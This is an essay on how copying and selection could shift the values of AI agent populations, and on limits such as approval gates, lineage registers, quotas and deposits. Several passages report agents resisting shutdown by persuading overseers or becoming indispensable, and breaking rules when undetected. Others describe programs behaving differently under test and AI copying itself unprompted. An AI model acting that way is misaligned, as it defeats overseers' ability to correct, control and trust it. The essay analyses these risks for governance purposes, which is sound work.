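# Limits on copying AI agents as a check on evolutionary selection

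## Copying, reproduction and selection among AI agents

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a trained model, that carries out tasks with some independence. It reads files, runs code, sends messages and picks its next step. Anyone who holds an agent's files can copy it quickly and run the copy on any suitable hardware. If operators make more copies of agents with one set of values than of agents with another, the average values of the population shift, even if no individual agent changes. Evolutionary biologists call this selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection among AI agents would favour deception and the pursuit of power, because companies and armies under competitive pressure would keep adopting the agents that win. Some writers therefore propose to limit copying through bans, permits, quotas or deposits.

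Such a shift could happen quickly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) list quick and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software. (A digital mind is a computer system that is conscious or otherwise matters morally for its own sake.) They think population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime, as long as somebody supplies the hardware. An operator can also delete an old system and immediately replace it with the newest edition. Hendrycks adds that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the time elapsed, and AI generations can be very short.

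### What a copy contains

Copying an agent means copying its weights, system prompt, memory and tools, which carry its values to different degrees. The weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model, and they hold most of its abilities and most of its habits of behavior. The system prompt is a standing text that gives the model its role and rules. Memory is the notes, files and past exchanges the agent can consult. Tools are the programs and accounts through which it acts.

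Engineers often make a new agent by keeping the weights and changing the rest. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes how teams at an email-security company build agents by picking tools and background information from a common catalogue and adding their own system prompt. Two agents seldom needed exactly the same behaviour, though the company found it tempting to share whole agents between teams. Agents can also pass on memory. Wroblewski's notes in *Crazy Agent Scale* (2026) describe a system called Intent, in which a long-running agent can hand over to a new one. The two exchange knowledge, and then the old agent shuts down. The new agent gets some of the old one's memory, but probably not all of it.

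An instance is one running copy of an AI system. A variant is a version whose weights, prompts, memory or code differ from those of its source. Even a tiny edit can create a variant. Hendrycks imagines a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", which would noticeably change the agent's values without changing its weights. Exact copies also become variants as they run, because each accumulates its own memory. Shulman and Bostrom leave open the moral question of whether an exact copy of a digital mind is a new person or the same person running in a second place.

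A lineage is a system together with all the copies and variants that descend from it. Whether a type of agent prospers or dies out in the long run depends on its lineage. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) measures this with what he calls the lineage exponent, the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of an AI's descendants. Fitness here means only the rate at which a type of agent reproduces, not its merit. A system with a thousand copies that are never copied again has a lower lineage exponent than one with a small lineage that continues.

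Harris places his programs on a tree, where each has a single parent, so it is clear which lineage a program belongs to. Real lineages are harder to trace. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The next version could count as a descendant of the model that wrote its code, of the model whose data it learned from, or of both. The same question arises when a model learns from the output of two rival companies' systems, and anyone who wants to ration copies by lineage will have to answer it.

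### How many agents run at once

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September 2026. It covers only one platform at one company, so it doesn't indicate the world total.

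Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, counted hours instead and found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Agent hours had overtaken human hours only in March, and in the research organisations the ratio had reached 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. People are struggling to keep up with the agents' output. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read it.

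The growth is steep, but it is hard to convert into a number of agents. Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Some of that rise could come from longer tasks or more expensive models rather than extra copies. A count of instances also doesn't measure variation, which selection needs. A population of thirty thousand identical agents cannot evolve until some of them change.

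### Three conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection. As Hendrycks states them, individuals vary in their traits, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. Biologists call the second condition inheritance, and Hendrycks calls it retention. The conditions do not require genes, and Hendrycks also applies them to ideas, firms and software.

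AI systems vary because companies build rival models and customers fit them to their own work. Hendrycks expects this to continue, because specialised agents serve their users better and a group of differing systems tends to be more accurate than any one of them. These are good reasons to expect variety in skills and tasks, but variety in values is harder to find. Two email classifiers with different instructions hardly differ in values in any way that should worry anyone, and instances of a single model share whatever dispositions it acquired in training. Hendrycks is mostly writing about future agents, to which users will give open-ended goals and looser constraints. The variation that selection requires looks easy to find among those agents. It also exists among today's agents, though it is perhaps rather weak in the traits that matter most.

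Inheritance is the condition for selection that AI systems meet best, since a digital copy can match its source bit for bit. Hendrycks requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, which can come from imitation or from old datasets and training environments that engineers reuse when they train a model from scratch. Harris expects less continuity once AI systems design their own successors, which may have little in common with their parents after a single generation.

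Both could be right, because inheritance works trait by trait. A successor might share almost no code with its parent and still have the parent's eagerness to please evaluators. But the low bar for inheritance supports Hendrycks's argument less than it seems to. If a value passes only weakly from one version to the next, copying erases most of the change that selection produces in it. It is easy to show that AI systems inherit some traits, but the argument about value change needs evidence that they inherit values.

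Differential reproduction is already visible in the market. Hendrycks compares AI systems to web browsers. Chrome spread, while Internet Explorer declined until Microsoft abandoned it and then built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Useful agents will spread in the same way, and he points out that agents that only appear useful may too.

For now people do the selecting, so the process resembles animal breeding more than evolution in the wild. In Harris's model, AI systems propose their successors and humans decide which proposals get computing power. Evidence from inside Anthropic fits that division of labour. Mint reports that, according to the company, Claude is not fully autonomous in any area of research and development it measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important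 contributions to model training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, so the human share of the work may not stay the same.

Selection goes on while humans choose, of course. Their choices are what sets the fitness of each type, and they can set it badly.

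### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions settle whether selection will occur and leave open how far it will move a population. Biologists calculate the second with the Price equation, named after George Price. It follows the average of any trait, z, from one generation to the next. In the form that Harris derives:

change in mean z = Cov(f / mean f, z) + Σ s × (z′ − z)

Here f is fitness, the number of offspring an agent of a given type leaves. The first term is a covariance, and it is positive when agents with a high z leave more offspring than average. The second term is the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by fitness. In that term, z′ is the average trait among a type's offspring, and s is the type's share of the population after weighting by fitness. Harris calls the first the selection term and the second the mutation term. For AI agents, mutation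 has to cover every edit, retraining or copying error that shifts the trait.

A population has 90 agents of type A and 10 of type B. The variable z is 1 for each B and 0 for each A, so its mean is B's share of the population, 0.10. The operators copy each A once and each B twice, then switch off the originals.

- Mean fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.
- The covariance is 0.1 × (2 / 1.1) − 0.1 = 0.082.
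- The copies are exact, so the second term is zero.

B's share rises from 10% to 18.2%. A head count agrees, since 20 of the 110 agents now running are Bs.

Switching off the originals increases B's share. If they keep running next to their copies, there are 30 Bs among 210 agents, or 14.3%. Each surviving original in effect counts as one of its own offspring, so fitness is 2 for an A and 3 for a B, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5. The size of the population doesn't affect B's share. With the originals again switched off, ten copies of each A and twenty of each B would still put B at 18.2%, in a population of 1,100.

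If one in ten copies of an A instead comes out as a B, perhaps because engineers retrained it for a new customer, nine of the 90 copies change type. B's share after one round is then 29 out of 110, or 26.4%. The mutation term is (90 / 110) × 0.1 = 0.082, as much as selection contributed. Even if the operators had allowed every agent exactly one copy, the same retraining would have raised B's share from 10% to 19%. A population's values can therefore change a lot even when all agents are copied at the same rate, and a limit that only equalizes those rates will not prevent this.

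The equation is true of any population for which someone can fill in the numbers, so it doesn't show which agents will have the higher f. Whether deceptive agents will out-reproduce honest ones depends on markets, evaluators and armies, and Hendrycks has to argue separately that they will.

Some proposals would allow only exact copies of agents. If every copy is exact and the trait is fitness itself, the change in mean fitness equals the variance of fitness divided by its mean (0.09 / 1.1 in the example). Variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. If fitness values also stay fixed, the types that operators copy most increase their share until only they are left.

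Harris shows that mean fitness is not guaranteed to rise when systems redesign their successors. In his model it can fall, even towards zero. He restores the guarantee by assuming that fitness has an upper bound and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, roughly one whose line of descendants stays just like it. Faithful copying is therefore part of what makes selection dependable.

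### Kinds of limit

A limit on copying can take at least six forms:

- A ban on self-replication forbids an agent to start a copy of itself unless a human has approved that particular copy.
- Human approval of each copy requires a person to sign off every new instance or variant, whether an agent or another person asked for it.
- A cap on the total fixes how many instances may run at once, all types together.
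- A quota per lineage allows a system and its descendants a fixed number of copies over a period.
- A deposit obliges anyone who creates a new mind to set aside money for its upkeep beforehand.
- An exact-copy rule permits copies and forbids variants.

In terms of the Price equation, the exact-copy rule affects the mutation term. The ban, cap, quota and deposit affect the number of copies, and case-by-case approval can affect both if the approver also checks what has changed.

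Some of these proposals were first made to address problems other than selection. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the deposit, which they call a bond, and permits that an authority would hand out by quota. They worry that digital minds with a fair claim to public support could multiply until they exhausted any welfare budget. A rule meant to protect welfare budgets may be poorly suited to limiting selection, since a bond screens for creators who can pay, whatever the values of the minds they create.

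The ban on self-replication also covers some ordinary delegation, as well as rogue programs that spread from server to server. An agent that starts a second instance of itself to share its workload is self-replicating even if its operator has given it general permission, because no human approved that particular copy. A regulator would have to forbid such delegation or write an exception for it, and the exception could cover most of the copying that agents do.

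## The case for keeping AI reproduction under human control

The worry that free copying could change what a population of minds values predates today's AI agents. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent beings but gradually eliminates everything people care about. Some agents in these futures spend part of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as play, art and friendship. They die out if rivals that spend everything on work and multiplying outcompete them. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of mind prosper.

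In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. He pointed out that an employer could cheaply copy a good worker and put the copies to work side by side. He expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group, for example by accepting deletion once a task is done. He thought superorganisms might override human values, but that their internal trust might also help to solve problems of global coordination.

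Bostrom and Shulman were mostly thinking about minds that descend from human ones. Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to the products of AI companies.

### From competition to selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish, even if nobody sets out to build a selfish one. His reasons are that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

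Hendrycks defends the premise about AI development with two fictional stories. In the optimistic one, a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it at a low enough price that rivals have little reason to develop their own. Its researchers are trustworthy, and their intentions determine what almost all advanced agents are like. Hendrycks finds this highly improbable because he expects many developers to build many agents that improve gradually.

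In the more pessimistic scenario, competing companies hand control to AI agents through a series of decisions that each make business sense at the time. A company checks its agents' work carefully at first, but after a year in which an agent's advertisements needed no correction, the checks look like a waste of money. The company stops writing detailed instructions and tells the agent to run the whole campaign, which may require giving it a bank account and authority over other agents. Firms that refuse to delegate lose to firms that do. Later, agents develop the next generation of agents, and by then humans have given up most of their say over which designs continue.

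Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. An AI agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that may break it when the fine is smaller than the profit. The two behave alike most of the time, but whenever an undetected offence would be profitable, the second does better, and its owner orders more like it. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to agents that make themselves hard to switch off, for instance by becoming essential to a power grid or by persuading their overseers that off-switches make the agents less reliable.

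This is a good argument for settings where nobody monitors how agents behave. Where customers or courts do notice, a less constrained agent can be a liability, and selection then favors more constrained ones. The premise about selfishness is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because Hendrycks defines the term broadly. He counts an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless as often selfish, so a population of AIs could become thoroughly selfish in his sense by automating office work well. To conclude that selection will also favor deception and the pursuit of power, he needs the further claim that those traits win customers, which is an empirical question.

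Humans also evolved, and many are kind, so Hendrycks asks whether the mechanisms that sustain altruism among people would also work for AIs. He considers reciprocity, kin selection, group selection, and morality and reason. Reciprocity works when each side expects to need the other again. Selfish humans need other people to get almost anything done, but AI agents may eventually not need humans at all.

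Biologists summarise kin selection in Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so a sacrifice that costs 1 unit pays if the sibling gains more than 2. If the same rule holds for software, two exact copies of an agent have an r of 1, and any sacrifice pays as long as the copy gains more than the helper loses. Between an agent and a human, r is close to zero, and no ordinary benefit is large enough. Kin selection among AI agents would thus tend to produce something like Shulman's superorganisms, whose members are loyal to each other and have no evolutionary reason to extend that loyalty to people.

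A forum post, *AI and Evolution*, objects that Hendrycks may underrate group selection. Altruists lose to the egoists they deal with, but a group of altruists can beat a group of egoists if its members can recognise each other and keep egoists out. This may well be true of AIs, but it would help people only if the altruism extended to them. The post also notes that an agent that spends resources on human welfare has fewer left for copying itself. Even an agent that reasons very well about ethics might not act on its conclusions.

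Hendrycks proposes careful design of agents' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. He also allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection. Human control over reproduction has a larger role in a later paper by two biologists and an AI researcher.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask when AI systems become able to undergo Darwinian evolution in their components, learning rules and deployment conditions. They think current trends may soon produce such systems.

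AI systems could evolve in two ways. In a breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody makes those decisions, and systems that persist and spread become more common, whatever their makers intended.

Breeding is already ordinary practice in computer science. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, takes several examples from the paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve prompts through repeated variation and selection, while AutoML-Zero evolved short programs out of basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Müller and colleagues see some newer methods as gradually moving towards an ecosystem, and point to the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version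 and tests the result. As its agents become better programmers, they also become better at writing their successors. But, as the philosopher Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, people still choose the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring. He regards today's AI as domesticated.

Farmers have bred cattle for thousands of years without losing control of them. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the traits farmers selected. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding has if anything made domestic animals easier to control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans can control cattle because humans have more of it. Each round of breeding AI narrows that advantage,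 so a breeder could lose control while still choosing every parent.

This argument assumes that ability and resistance to control are what biologists call correlated traits, so that selection on one also changes the other. This is plausible for some skills, since planning a way around an obstacle is much the same task whether the obstacle is a software bug or a permission check. Researchers would have to measure how strong the correlation is in each model, and whether training can weaken it.

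A system can do harm in an ecosystem without being intelligent. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. Cyanobacteria unintentionally filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to older forms of life. Müller and colleagues add that humans have known weaknesses, such as an appetite for sugar and a desire for affection, and that current language models can already exploit the desire for affection. This is why they care less than most writers about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every cognitive task. They suggest, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that a more critical milestone may be when AI becomes complex enough to evolve towards further complexity.

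Supporters of human control expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. An animal's offspring don't inherit what it learned during its life, but an engineer can write an agent's improvements into the files that its successors inherit. Bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and an agent could similarly search public code for a function that would help it spread. Biological mutations are mostly random, while a language model can reason about which changes to try.

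The paper's largest claim is that all this could amount to a major transition in evolution, a term Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made famous in 1995 for the rare occasions when life reorganised itself at a deeper level. The authors see early signs in the growing complexity of AI systems and in teams of agents that work as a unit. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) replies that similar changes also happen on a smaller scale during ordinary evolution, so they do not yet show that a transition is under way.

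Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that humans still keep AI systems running, that known agents cannot fully replicate themselves and that breeder scenarios are less likely to end in catastrophe, according to The Brighter Side of News. By July they sounded more urgent. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without an explicit instruction, and argued that nobody should wait for certainty when the worst outcome is the collapse of society.

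### Parasites in Tierra and Avida

The claim that uncontrolled replicators turn selfish rests on more than rabies and cyanobacteria. Novella's *Evolving AI* (2026) quotes Müller and colleagues as saying that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. In some of the simplest, researchers let small programs copy themselves inside a computer and watch what evolves.

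More than thirty years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, one of the best-known systems of digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves within a computer's memory. Occasional copying errors produce mutations, and the programs compete for memory and processing time. Ray gave them no goal. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that shorter programs that copied themselves faster evolved early on. Then parasites appeared, which skipped the demanding steps of copying and relied on other programs to reproduce. Hosts evolved resistance, and hyper-parasites followed. Some programs began to cooperate, and cheats invaded them.

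Christoph Adami says in the magazine article *Digital Evolution* that he regarded Tierra as a proof of concept and wanted an experimental system more like a laboratory culture of bacteria. He created Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, researchers using Avida can define tasks, such as adding two numbers, and give extra processing time to programs that perform them, which lets those programs reproduce faster. An Avida program copies itself one instruction at a time. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that a copying error replaces the correct instruction with a random one.

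Control over the rewards doesn't guarantee the intended result. In a survey of AI deception quoted by the forum user Endward23 (2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe an experimenter who tried to limit how fast programs reproduced in simulated evolution. The experimenter measured each variant's reproduction rate in a test environment and eliminated any that were too quick. The programs evolved to reproduce slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time.

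*The Many Ways AIs Behave Badly* collects similar cases. In one, programs playing noughts and crosses on an unlimited board requested absurdly distant moves. The opposing programs used more and more memory to represent the board and crashed.

Avida experiments found that when mutation rates are high, programs that copy themselves slowly but tolerate errors tend to displace faster, more fragile ones. Researchers then studied the same question in the laboratory with phage, viruses that infect bacteria. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* cites this work as a sign that Avida can produce results relevant to biology more broadly.

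Tierra shows that cheating requires neither intelligence nor intent, but it's a weaker guide to what AI agents will do. A Tierra program does little besides copy itself, whereas people do most of the copying of AI agents, because the agents are useful. Tierra's parasites also needed access to their neighbours' code, which Avida hinders by keeping each program in a protected memory space. The design of the environment therefore partly determines which kinds of cheating can evolve. These small programs also contain nothing like the values that an AI agent acquires in training. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026) describes programs somewhat closer to useful software, which both replicate and compute polynomials. The tasks shaped how the programs replicated, and replication changed how they came to solve the tasks.

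### Selection among language-model agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studies selection directly in AI agents. Twenty agents sold answers to arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they wrote. The experimenters removed agents that went bankrupt. To create each replacement, they had the model rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors with some variation.

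After 25 rounds, accuracy in the market that fined mistakes had risen from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for text, agents wrote about half as much as before, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. That market did not directly reward or penalize accuracy, but the model does better at such sums when it writes out its working, so prompts that cut the working short also make its answers less accurate. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and the amount of text was 0.82.

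The change came from selection on whole lineages. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for text, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so scheming cannot explain the result. In a comparison without prices, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round, and accuracy drifted up from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. If so, accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for text despite the mutations.

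This experiment is useful evidence for Müller and colleagues' case. Within 25 rounds, selecting real language-model agents on one trait also changed another, which is the mechanism behind their worry about breeding for cognitive ability. But Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two traits they already knew were linked, and bad arithmetic is very different from deception. The experiment doesn't show whether ability and resistance to control are linked as tightly.

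### Agents with no interest in reproducing

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that AI agents built with no wish to multiply would still be drawn into evolutionary competition. In his view, the first advanced AI system that can replicate itself and hold its descendants to a stable design will start a lineage. If its descendants reproduce faster than they die, the lineage grows exponentially. Agents that never reproduce then have to compete for resources with a growing population.

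A lineage of agents that multiplies can quickly catch up with a much larger population that doesn't. If it starts with one agent and grows by 1% a day, it will match a population of a million in about 1,390 days, a little under four years, provided that it can get the hardware.

Schwitzgebel was responding to Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, which imagines technology so advanced that people can have virtually anything they want. He objects that even a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light has finite resources, and that successful lineages would fill the space. He does not predict hostile competition, since evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour benevolence or loyalty. But he guesses that a future without reproductive competition would be unstable, because one exponentially growing lineage is enough to restart it.

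He offers this as a point about utopias and doesn't propose any limit on copying. If he is right, though, a limit that binds only careful developers achieves little, and it may leave their agents with a shrinking share of the population. Müller and colleagues use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that AI reproduction should be under central human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they think this control must be complete, since any gap would favour the systems best able to slip through it.

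### Three proposals and what they would require

Müller and colleagues propose to restrict replication, treat model variants as genetic material and change selection pressures. These proposals roughly correspond to copying, inheritance and differences in fitness, the ingredients of evolution.

The Brighter Side of News describes gating replication as requiring human approval for deployment and for any action by which a system hosts itself. In practice, someone has to decide which actions count, such as renting a server or downloading model weights, prevent agents from taking them without approval, and provide staff to review requests. The workload depends on how many actions require approval, and it would be heavy if they included starting any new instance, even for ordinary delegation. If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform needed one approval a day, and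 each approval took one minute, reviews would take 500 hours a day and require more than 60 full-time staff. Even then, a minute would be too short to examine an agent properly.

Novella reports stricter advice for researchers who evolve AI systems on purpose. They should run the systems in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the outside world, and release the result only after they have tested and understood it. Novella wonders whether this is enough, because a deceptive system might seem safe until its release.

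The proposal about genetic material covers adapters, fine-tunes and merges. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. A fine-tune is a model after further training, and a merge combines the weights of several models. Müller and colleagues want reviewers to know the origin of each one and examine it. Developers would need a register of variants, a way to prove that a file matches its entry, and criteria for rejecting a variant. Since a merge has at least two parents, the register would have to allow several parents per entry. It would also have to include prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents evolved through their prompts alone, so a register limited to adapters, fine-tunes and merges would have recorded no change.

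Reshaping selection pressures means making harmful traits unprofitable, and the leading example is deception, which developers would make costly through routine testing. Suppose that deceptive agents would get 20% more copies than honest ones, and that testers catch and withdraw a share p of the deceptive agents before anyone copies them. The fitness of deceptive agents relative to honest ones is then

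1.2 × (1 − p)

which falls below 1 as soon as p exceeds one sixth. A test that catches only a fifth of the deceivers would make deception decline. That sounds encouraging, but the deceivers that go on to reproduce are the ones the test missed. If their descendants inherit whatever hid them, p falls from one generation to the next, much as it did with the programs that reproduced slowly only under test. Testers would have to keep changing their tests. Somebody with authority would also have to make sure that a failed test really does stop the copying.

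Müller and colleagues also propose licences, staged releases, audits, ways to override a system, and more research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Several of these would be reasonable precautions even if AI agents never evolved.

### Measurable thresholds

A regulator who accepted all of this would still need to know which systems it applies to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but think it will be hard to govern with until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI risk management. The assessor would look beyond the model and ask whether the whole system around it contains a working evolutionary loop. At minimum this means checking for five properties:

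- The system replicates autonomously or creates new instances.
- Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in a form that later versions can inherit.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion exert selection pressure.
- The system can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud resources, robots or an institution's workflows.

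Rana and Singh see a reason for urgency in Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills, memory and subagents during a continuous run. An assessment that covers only the model before release would miss those changes.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records covering adapters, merges, system prompts, memory states, tool libraries and deployment settings. Records that left out prompts would miss agents that evolve through prompt changes. Release would depend on fixed conditions, including that the agent run in a sandbox and not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would have to carry a signature that the developer could revoke, and an independent party would have to log the agent's high-risk tool calls. The agent would also have to pass shutdown tests that the developer had specified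 in advance, including under conditions unlike those it was trained for.

An auditor could answer yes or no to most of these conditions, which makes them more usable than a general demand for human control. They aren't quite the measurements that Rana and Singh ask for, because the proposal gives no figure for how much replication, or how strong a selection pressure, should trigger controls. Many ordinary business agents arguably have four of the five properties already, since their prompts persist, engineers vary the prompts, customers choose among the agents, and the agents have tools to act with. For those agents the assessment depends on what counts as autonomous replication, and Pilgrim and colleagues' market is a reason to read that property broadly. None of their agents could copy itself, so the experimental set-up did all the copying, and the only tool any agent had was for submitting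 answers. An assessor who examined any single agent would have found nothing to report while accuracy across the market was collapsing.

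## The case for permits, quotas and deposits on new digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom's case for permits and deposits would hold even if copying never changed anyone's values. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues mainly from fairness and welfare. It asks how humans could share money and political power with minds that multiply far faster, which would be just as much of a problem if every copy were perfectly faithful. In a later list of tentative theses, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn briefly that unregulated evolution could override the values of governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run.

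The argument covers only AI systems that matter morally for their own sake, and nobody knows when such systems will exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts. The experts' median estimates gave a 20% chance that somebody creates a computer system with subjective experience by 2030, and 50% by 2050. Their median estimate was also that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contains too many people who already consider the subject important.

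Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts systems that look like candidates for moral concern because they have traits such as stable goals, a personality and the ability to learn, without addressing whether they are conscious. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He expects demand to limit the numbers more than computing power does. That is reassuring only while people want digital minds for ordinary reasons, such as companionship or office work, because demand would have no obvious ceiling if each new mind also brought a stipend or a vote.

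### Wages and basic income

Companies will keep building digital workers, and hardware to run them on, as long as a worker earns more than it costs. Each addition pushes wages down. Shulman and Bostrom think wages could fall towards what they call machine subsistence, the bare cost of keeping a digital mind running. Humans, who need food and housing, might not survive on that, and neither might older digital minds that get less work out of the same hardware.

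A government could tax the economy and pay everyone a basic income. But suppose a fund of $200 billion a year pays 10 million people $20,000 each, and 1,000 digital minds then gain an equal claim and double in number every month.

| Months | Digital minds | Equal share per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $19,998 |
| 6 | 64,000 | $19,873 |
| 12 | 4.1 million | $14,188 |
| 18 | 262 million | $735 |
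| 24 | 16.8 billion | $12 |

After six months the payment has fallen by less than 1%, and a government could easily conclude that there was no problem. A year and a half later, the payment is too small to buy one human's lunches for a week. Making the fund ten times larger would delay the collapse by only about three months and ten days, because the share halves every month once nearly all claimants are digital.

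Monthly doubling is an assumption, and it is far faster than anything Shiller forecasts. If the minds doubled once a year, the same decline would take 24 years. The fund might also grow, since an economy with billions of digital workers would be very rich. But to prevent the decline, it would have to grow as fast as the number of claimants, and a population that can copy itself will tend to grow faster.

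A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, challenges the assumption that fairness requires equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people call this unfair discrimination. A government could likewise pay humans more than digital minds if humans need more money to survive.

This is a good objection to the equal stipend, but the fund would still become unaffordable without one. If humans kept their $20,000 and each digital mind got only $10 a year for its upkeep, the digital minds would cost an extra $168 billion after two years, nearly doubling the bill, and $336 billion a month later. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that allocating money by need can favor digital minds over humans. If the aim is to do the most good with each dollar, the money that buys a human one more day might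 buy a digital mind a year. The forum post is right that they give little evidence for such low running costs. But if digital minds turn out to be expensive, fewer people will make them, and the problem will be smaller.

### Elections

Equal voting rights create the same problem. If a candidate in a district with a million voters copied herself, and the number of copies doubled every month, they would be a majority within 20 months. The new voters needn't be copies of an existing voter. Bostrom and Shulman imagine factories producing minds that reliably support whatever cause the buyer chooses. They conclude that a society with this technology must either regulate the creation of minds or give up one person, one vote in its present form. A digital majority could also rewrite tax and property law, and so repeal a country's solution to the stipend problem.

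Humans could keep votes and money for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom take this option seriously because states already treat their own citizens more generously than needier foreigners, but they are uneasy about it because people once used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans. An appeal to community doesn't clearly exclude digital minds, since someone might have closer ties to a digital colleague than to a distant stranger.

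The remaining option is to limit the number of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think a society that wants to keep its welfare system needs some mix of unequal treatment and limits on reproduction. Limits look better the more one dislikes having a permanent lower class of citizens.

### Short lives

Cheap copying also makes a mind easy to replace. Once a better version is available, the owner would earn more by running it on the old mind's hardware, and so has a reason to delete the old mind. A firm with 10,000 digital workers that replaced them all every month would start and end 120,000 lives a year.

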